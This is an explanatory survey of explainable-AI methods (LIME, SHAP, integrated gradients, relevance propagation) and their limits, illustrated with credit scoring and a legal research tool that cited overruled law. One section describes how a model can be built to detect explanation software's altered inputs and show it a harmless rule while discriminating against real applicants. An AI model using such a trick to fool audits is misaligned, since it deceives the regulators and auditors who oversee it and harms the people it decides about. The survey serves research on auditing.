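# Explaining large neural components: which methods work, where they fail on language models, and why legal output is hard to check

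## What it means to explain a large neural component

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of this research studies one model at a time, but deployed systems seldom consist of just one. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that a system may combine several models that predict different things, add decision logic that turns the predictions into actions, and put business rules such as blacklists on top. A neural submodel, or neural component, is a trained neural network that serves as one part of such a system. A large one contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values, so nobody can learn how the component behaves by reading its code.

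### Three systems with a network inside

In a simple example from lending, a bank's model estimates whether an applicant will repay, using the bank's own records and fraud and credit scores that outside companies produce with their own models. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, simulated such a chain, with a neural network as the credit scorer. When they explained the bank's model alone, the fraud and credit scores were extremely important, which gives a rejected applicant almost no useful information. They then carried the explanation back through the scorers to the original data. The fraud score depended heavily on how many months had passed since the applicant's oldest account opened, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on a payment. In practice, this second step is harder because the companies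 treat their models as trade secrets.

A self-driving car has a similar structure. A vision network turns camera images into a description of the scene (a pedestrian, ahead and to the left), and a separate planner decides whether to brake. An explanation of the planner alone can trace the decision back only to the pedestrian in that description. Finding out whether the vision network responded to a person or a shadow requires explaining that submodel too. Chen and colleagues tested a small version of this arrangement, in which an image network extracted features from pictures of handwritten digits and a second model used those features to recognise zeros. Their method traced the second model's output back to the pixels and gave weight to both the ink of the zero and the blank space in its middle.

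The third system is a legal research tool. A lawyer types a question, a search component finds cases and statutes that seem relevant, a language model uses them to write an answer with citations, and a checker tests the citations. Searching for documents and then answering from them is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its benefit with a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model without search has only what it learned in training, and for an obscure case it may give a realistic but wrong year. The search step supplies the year from a database record. The checker looks up each cited authority in a legal database and compares it with the answer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested language models that run their own searches to do this job. Each part can fail separately. The search can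 miss the controlling case, the language model can misstate a case that the search found, and the checker can pass a bad citation. Explaining the language model alone will not show why the search missed a case.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes as the two usual choices. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-page legal memo therefore takes several hundred runs, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later run. If the software draws at random, the same question can get different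 answers.

Within one run, each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. This list is the initial value of a running internal state that the model keeps for each position in the text. Researchers call it the residual stream. The model consists of layers, and each layer takes the current state as input and adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of its neurons.

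An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position in the text so far and brings the current position a weighted mix of what those positions hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head matches the second "Aunt" with the first, puts its weight on the word that followed the first, and carries "Sally" forward. Neurons, by contrast, work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the layer adds the results back into the state.

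After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

where LN rescales the state, the matrix $W_U$ produces the scores, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one.

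Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, so the final state equals the initial embedding plus everything the heads and neurons contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the study of model internals because it lets researchers ask what each part added. However, the contributions are not independent, since each later one depends on the earlier ones.

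Each probability is the chance that a particular piece of text comes next. In legal text, a model may give "burden" a probability of 0.98 after "undue", but this is not the probability that the undue burden test is still good law. No step in the computation above looks up whether a court has overruled a case.

### Explaining to whom, and explaining what

There is no agreed definition of a good explanation. One useful way around this is to ask whether a model can be explained to a particular audience for a particular purpose, rather than in general. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. Under this definition, a model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, the audience can understand the language, and the explanation meets its purpose. The paper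 builds a formal test for whole models on this basis.

Merry and colleagues also separate the claim in an explanation from the evidence for it, using an example from medicine. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, while a pharmacologist can examine the trials behind the claim. Similarly, with the legal tool, any lawyer can follow the claim "The model took this standard from the second case in the search results." The evidence might be an experiment in which an engineer removed that case, ran the model again and compared the answers.

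The purposes of an explanation can conflict. Martens and colleagues list five: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn. In their credit examples, a ranking of the top 100 input features is less useful to a rejected applicant than learning that another $200 of income would have led to approval. But telling applicants that they needed an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's private threshold. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, discusses an explanation that names the applicant's age. Applicants can't change their age to get approved, but they could use the explanation as an argument in a discrimination case.

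An explanation must also specify what it explains. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a local explanation as an account of how a model arrived at its prediction for one specific input, and a global explanation as an account of how the model works overall. For the legal tool, a local explanation would cover why one answer applied a particular standard, and a global explanation would cover how the model treats overruled cases. Success with one kind does not guarantee success with the other. For example, a finding that one retrieved case drove one answer may not hold for the next question.

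Researchers choose separately whether to look inside a network and how many cases they aim to cover. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) comes close to equating global explanation with looking inside the network, because it divides the subject into local explainability, which concerns particular outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which concerns inner workings. But an explanation can be both internal and local, as in a line of work described by Barez and colleagues that traces internal parts through the network for a single query.

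### Faithfulness and plausibility

People judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation appears, or how well it fits human reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) restates these standard definitions for language models. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender's explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use, but the applicant may still find this reasonable. At a 2022 panel that the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported in *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the philosopher Boris Babic compared after-the-fact explanations of this sort to a court clerk who explains a denial of parole by saying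 that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt, which fits the observed case but gives no insight into the decision.

The plausibility of an explanation depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms may persuade a layperson to accept an explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot. The same is presumably true of a client and a lawyer reading the same legal memo. Ratings from ordinary users are therefore weak evidence of how a specialist would judge an explanation.

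Faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this to the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. An engineer can record every number in a network, but recording them does not reveal which humanly understandable description of them is right. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. A common test removes the words that an explanation names as important and checks whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the explanation looks unfaithful. However, as Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, a language model may ignore the input and complete the task from what it absorbed in training. An unchanged output could then mean that the model never used those words, or that it used them originally and relied on a substitute once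 they were removed.

The word "faithful" has another meaning that causes confusion, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Some researchers call an output faithful when it matches the text the user supplied. A summary that matches the retrieved judgment is faithful in that sense, but the match doesn't show how the model computed the summary.

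### Three questions about one answer

When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, one answer from Lexis+ AI, a product of the publisher LexisNexis, relied on the undue burden standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, once the leading US case on abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the correct standard was rational basis review, which is far easier for a restriction to satisfy. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. (LLRX (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, cautions that the study seems to have covered older versions of the products. The example is useful for its structure, whatever the current error rate.)

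Magesh and colleagues hold that the model produced this answer by relying on the description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*. That is a reasonable reading, but they inferred it from the answer and its citation, since the product is closed to outsiders. The model may instead have reproduced the standard from its training text, which presumably contained decades of opinions applying *Casey*, and cited *Reynolds* because the search had supplied it. Determining which explanation is correct would require examining the model itself.

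To ask whether there is good reason to believe the answer is to ask for a justification, meaning reasons that support the answer whether or not they caused the model to give it. A real case that describes the standard and has not itself been overruled looks like such a reason, and a lawyer in a hurry might accept it, but because of *Dobbs* it no longer supports the answer. A lawyer can discover this by searching later case law, without knowing anything about the network.

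The statement is false because the law had changed. But many legal questions have no clear answer, and legal theorists disagree about what makes an answer correct.

A correct answer can also cite a source that doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count this as a hallucination because the answer falsely presents the case as support.

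Suppose a complete trace of the Lexis+ AI model confirmed the *Reynolds* account in every detail. The explanation would be entirely faithful, but the answer would still be wrong. As Merry and colleagues write, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." The evidence in their framework supports claims about what the model does, not about whether the model fits the world.

The credit scorer raises the same difficulty. Martens and colleagues note that "Why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", because a model may rely on accurate proxies rather than causes. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it), and uses it to argue that the right to an explanation in EU consumer credit law should include a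 legal justification as well as a technical account. This argument favors a broad reading of the law, and others defend narrower ones.

Babic and the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez both argued at the Schwartz Reisman Institute panel for caring less about explanation and more about testing. Babic compared this to prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process behind them. The comparison only partly applies to legal research. A law firm can learn from test results how often a tool errs, but a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for the particular proposition in it. A faithful explanation helps here because a lawyer who learns that an answer rests on *Reynolds* knows which case to read and what to check next.

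That benefit depends on the lawyer checking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses the reasoning text that language models display. It finds no evidence that explanations lead people to reject wrong recommendations, and cites evidence that specific explanations make people more likely to follow them.

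## Attributing an output to its inputs

Feature attribution scores how much each of a model's inputs contributed to one output. For a bank's credit-scoring model, an attribution might give an applicant's income 40 points and late payments minus 60. Most methods measure these scores against a baseline, a neutral value used in place of an absent input. LIME and SHAP only need to run the model, while integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also need access to its internals.

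### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply in the neighborhood of a single input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Describe the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words, which turns some of the ones into zeros.
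3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy departs further from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a set number of words. Its coefficients are the scores.

As a formula, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For images, the ones and zeros stand for patches of similar pixels, which LIME either keeps or grays out.

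The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so it works on any classifier, but it has to run the classifier many times. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but an image network took around ten minutes per prediction on 2016 hardware.

LIME's developers acknowledged two limits. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will match it. Some behavior also can't be described in terms of words or image patches. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which graying out patches cannot isolate. Because LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, a second run can also produce somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty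 in the fitting procedure and warns users not to overlook them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Suppose a scorer returns 0 with no inputs, 10 with input A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both, while a third input, C, never changes the score. Each input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

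| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B (three orders) | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| B before A (three orders) | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The scores sum to 50, as they should, but the effects of A alone and B alone add up to only 30. The other 20 appears only when both are present, and the averaging gives half of it to each. Suppose a second scorer returns 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 50 with both. A and B don't interact in this scorer, yet the Shapley values are again 20, 30 and 0. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether A would still be worth 20 without B. This is a serious limitation when inputs matter in combination, as facts often do in a legal judgment.

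For a set $F$ of inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before input $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME, Shapley values and several other methods under one description, and named their own version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the base value sum to the output (local accuracy, which other writers call completeness). An absent input scores zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination,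 its score does not fall (consistency). LIME can violate the first and third because its weights are a matter of judgment. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs and $|z'|$ is the number present. With four inputs, a combination of one or three gets a weight of 1/4, and a combination of two gets 1/8. They called this version Kernel SHAP.

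The exact calculation covers every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each new input. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. In practice, the software samples combinations or, for neural networks, uses faster approximations that exploit their layers. Chen and colleagues extend the same values across several models in their credit example.

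A harder problem is deciding what to put in place of an absent input, since most models can't run with one missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes three common options. The analyst can insert a fixed reference value, insert values from a reference population, or average over the values that are likely given the inputs still present. The choice can completely change the result. Suppose a scorer uses income and ignores rent, in a population where people with high incomes pay high rents. If the analyst fills in absent inputs from the whole population, rent scores zero, because changing it never changes the output. If the analyst conditions on the inputs present, rent gets some of the credit, because a high rent makes a high income more likely. Both are correct Shapley values, but only the first shows whether the scorer uses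 rent. Conditioning avoids running the model on improbable people, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous rent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditioning, then suggested treating inputs as independent to make the calculation manageable.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network allows an approach that takes less computation, because software can compute its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. But the gradient alone is a poor attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input's attribution is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output.

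Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1.

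The method's designers valued three of its properties. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in one place and produce different outputs, that place gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance means that two networks get the same scores if they return the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. The method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, though a translation network took up to 1,000. Completeness also provides a check on the calculation, which used too few steps if the scores don't sum to the required difference.

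Integrated gradients sometimes agrees with Shapley values. If the scorer from the worked example varies smoothly, as $10a+20b+20ab$, integrated gradients also gives A 20 and B 30, and hides the interaction in the same way. But the two methods disagree on a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input sets the output along the whole line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

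They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four replacement uniqueness results, each from a different set of axioms. So the method has a principled basis, but which principles single it out is partly a matter of choice.

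The baseline also has to be chosen with care. For images, it is usually a black picture. The formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the network relies on its darkness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings filled with zeros. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that it is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

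### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the other end of the network. They treat the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back through the layers to the inputs, keeping the total constant on the way. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends each neuron $i$ that feeds it a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

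$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $k$. Each neuron then adds up the shares it has received and passes the total further back.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10, which is divided between two input neurons in proportion to their contributions. If they contribute 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. If they contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2 and the shares become 15 and −5. The shares grow without limit as the sum approaches zero. The epsilon rule, a common fix, adds a small number to the sum before dividing. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied this rule to the final layer of networks that classify tissue images, and used different rules for the earlier layers.

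Bach and colleagues deliberately present a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, rather than a single algorithm. The drawback is that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a small counterexample. This is a problem when describing a network's behavior, but it may matter less when explaining how a particular network computes its output.

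| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of model runs | Implementation invariance; completeness and sensitivity not guaranteed |
| Kernel SHAP | Inputs, outputs and background data | Up to $2^M$ combinations of $M$ inputs, fewer with sampling | Completeness, missingness and consistency, for exact values |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry |
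| Relevance propagation | All weights and activations | One backward pass | Constant total across layers; no implementation invariance |

### Where attribution works well

These methods suit components that have a few named inputs and return one number, such as the bank's credit scorer. With ten such inputs, Shapley values can be computed exactly, and a person can read every score and understand what it refers to. In a test on models that used at most ten words for any one prediction, so that the words that mattered were known, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them.

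Attribution methods have also been good at exposing models that rely on the wrong features, which test accuracy alone can miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the newsgroup test, at 88.6 percent, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69 percent.

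In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, though some of the change may come from the second look, because no comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations.

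Integrated gradients has also helped researchers find errors of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues used it to find that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They found a design flaw in a chemistry network after noticing that atoms with different neighbors received identical attribution scores.

A newer use of Shapley values is to test whether a model treats groups differently. A lender's model might favor a group on one input and penalize it on another, leaving approval rates equal. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a second model that tries to predict a person's group from only the Shapley values of the lender's decisions. If it does better than chance, the lender's model treats the groups differently, regardless of approval rates.

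In all of these cases, the attribution gives a lead that someone can then confirm by testing on new data, retraining without the suspect words, or inspecting the design. The methods look much weaker when people rely on the scores alone.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For these networks, attribution methods produce a "saliency map" that highlights the important pixels. The first test replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the network, and compared the maps before and after. The second compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize.

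Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp outlines in an image without using a trained model.

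With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of scrambling. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline probably remained because the formula multiplies by the input, which carries features of the picture into the map. Adebayo and colleagues note that some common forms of relevance propagation approximate a similar product. The scores do depend on the network, but a person looking at the map may not notice when they have become meaningless.

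*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed. Adebayo and colleagues described their paper as a step toward better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and researchers have used it that way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, runs the weight-scrambling test on its own new image model and reports that the maps change substantially. But passing shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, and a meaningless function of the weights would pass too.

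### Disagreement between methods

Methods that explain the same prediction can disagree about how inputs affected it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

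The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One of these, COMPAS, has seven facts about each criminal defendant and a label for the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

The methods disagreed more on text. For a classifier of news sentences, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same rank in both lists. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods were compared on patches or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation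 of 0.001 on pixels.

When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86 percent of their responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

The methods may disagree because they measure different things, and results on COMPAS offer some support for this. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradients measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while the second pair measures something closer to an input's contribution relative to a baseline. An input can have a large contribution even when changing it slightly would no longer affect the output, as in the network whose output went flat. More generally, *Towards Unified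 Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, as ways of fitting a simple model near an input. The methods differ in their definition of "near" and their measure of fit.

This explains much of the disagreement but doesn't help a user who never chose between the questions. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, covering assumptions such as the baseline and the treatment of absent inputs. The checklist would let a reader see that two conflicting explanations had used different baselines, though it can't determine which method to use.

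*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that different attribution methods agree more. That could spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods with similar assumptions can be wrong in the same way.

### Models built to fool the methods

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on altered inputs, which often look unnatural. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They began with a classifier that decided purely by race or, in a dataset of German loan applicants, by gender. They then built a harmless classifier that ignored the sensitive attribute, and trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies. The combined system used the discriminatory classifier when the detector judged a record real, and the harmless one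 otherwise.

The system therefore made discriminatory decisions about real people, while the explanation software mostly received outputs from the harmless rule. Across three datasets, on reoffending, violent crime and credit, standard versions of LIME and SHAP produced explanations that hid the system's reliance on race or gender.

The attack requires someone who intends to deceive, so it is weak evidence of how often explanations of honestly built models mislead. It matters a great deal for regulation, where the party under scrutiny supplies the model. Ferrara's test for unequal treatment would presumably be vulnerable to the same attack if it computed its Shapley values from unrealistic records. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack.

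An auditor could also detect the discrimination more simply, by comparing approval rates by race in the actual records. This works because the disguise affects only the explanations, and the decisions about real people remain as biased as before.

### What the scores cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people can't safely use attributions from certain methods to predict how changing an input would change the output, though they often do. A positive score for income doesn't guarantee that more income would help, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input makes no difference. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get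 on its own.

The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose a scorer returns 0 for the baseline income and 60 for the applicant's income. Completeness requires an attribution of 60 to income, regardless of the scorer's outputs at other incomes. At the applicant's income, the output might be rising in one such model, flat in another, and falling in a third. All three get the same attribution, but earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score only in the first. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

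Bilodeau and colleagues frame this as a statistical test in which a user uses the attribution to decide, for example, whether the model's output rises or falls with income near this applicant. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss both for every model whose output rises and for every model whose output falls.

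That is a worst-case guarantee. Linear models are an exception, and plain gradients do answer questions about extremely small changes. Real networks may also be better behaved than the ones in the proof, but the researchers found failures on average too, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results, but the theorems show that this doesn't follow.

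A direct alternative to attribution scores is to decide what you want to know and test it by running the model many times. To find out whether another $200 of income would get an applicant approved, you can raise the income by $200 and run the scorer again. For a component with a dozen inputs, this takes little compute and answers the applicant's question better than any attribution score. It gets harder as the number of possible changes grows, and a language model that processes thousands of tokens and generates hundreds has far more possible changes than a credit scorer.

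Strongly correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means putting every pair in order. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has verified it. Suppose that income and rent carry nearly the same information. One training run may then produce an accurate model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it changes from one run to the next. A bank that retrains its scoring model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different "main reason" each time, with no change in accuracy. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. The paper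 includes a template for disclosing such instability.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also traces the problem to correlated inputs, and shows that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For the scorer in the worked example, that would mean reporting that A and B together are worth 50, without dividing the 50 between them. However, the approach builds the grouping into a network's training, so it doesn't help explain a component that is already in use.

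## Combining explanations of parts into an explanation of the whole

Attribution methods treat a component as a single block between its inputs and its output. Another approach is to divide the component into parts small enough to explain one at a time, then combine the explanations. Programmers understand ordinary software this way, because they write each function for a stated job and can read how the functions fit together. Training doesn't give the parts of a neural network stated jobs, so researchers have to find the parts and show what each one does and what they do together.

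### A test for a complete explanation

Researchers have long treated some models, such as regressions and decision trees, as explainable by nature. LIME relies on this assumption when it replaces a complicated model with a small linear one. Merry and colleagues found no agreed way to test the assumption, so they designed a test that a developer could apply and a regulator could check. They represent a model as a graph, in which each node is an input or an operation and each connection carries a number from one node to the next. For a model to pass, its developer must supply a claim, with evidence, for every part of the graph and for every place where parts combine.

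A developer might claim that a part produces a U-shaped risk curve over age, with the lowest risk at 50. If the part is small, the developer can derive this from its formula. Suppose the part computes $\beta_1(\text{age}-50)^2+\beta_0$, with $\beta_1$ positive. The derivative, $2\beta_1(\text{age}-50)$, is zero at 50 and the second derivative is positive, so the minimum is at 50. For larger parts the algebra becomes unmanageable and the developer has to experiment, for example by removing the part to see whether the U-shape disappears, or by replacing it with a simple formula to see whether the output stays the same. These experiments can only show that the claim fits the cases tested.

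Structural coverage measures how much of the graph these claims account for. A node counts as covered only if the explained part includes all of its outgoing connections. In a model where one input feeds two hidden units and both feed the output, an explanation of the route through the first unit covers that unit and the output. It doesn't cover the second unit, which is outside the route, or the input, which also feeds the second unit. Two of the four nodes are covered, so structural coverage is 50 percent.

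Compositional coverage concerns how a model combines the outputs of its parts. If one part computes a risk of 2 from age and another computes a risk of 3 from blood pressure, the model might add them and return 5, or multiply them and return 6. Explaining each part separately doesn't establish which it does, so each combination needs its own claim and evidence. Claims about groups of parts build on claims about single parts, up to one claim that describes how the whole model turns inputs into an output.

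A regression with five variables passes easily. It computes $y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_5x_5$. The claim for each variable is that it adds a certain amount per unit, and the evidence is its coefficient. The parts combine only by adding five amounts, which a person can understand.

With 10,000 variables, the developer can still write a correct claim for every one, so structural coverage is complete. But the top-level claim, that all 10,000 contributions add up, is true and shows only that the model is linear. It doesn't help a reader see which variables matter or why one person got a high score. If the variables fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics, laboratory results and medications, the developer could do better by explaining each group before combining them. There may be no such groups if software generated the variables. Merry and colleagues conclude that a regression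 of this size is probably not explainable in any useful sense, though they allow for exceptions.

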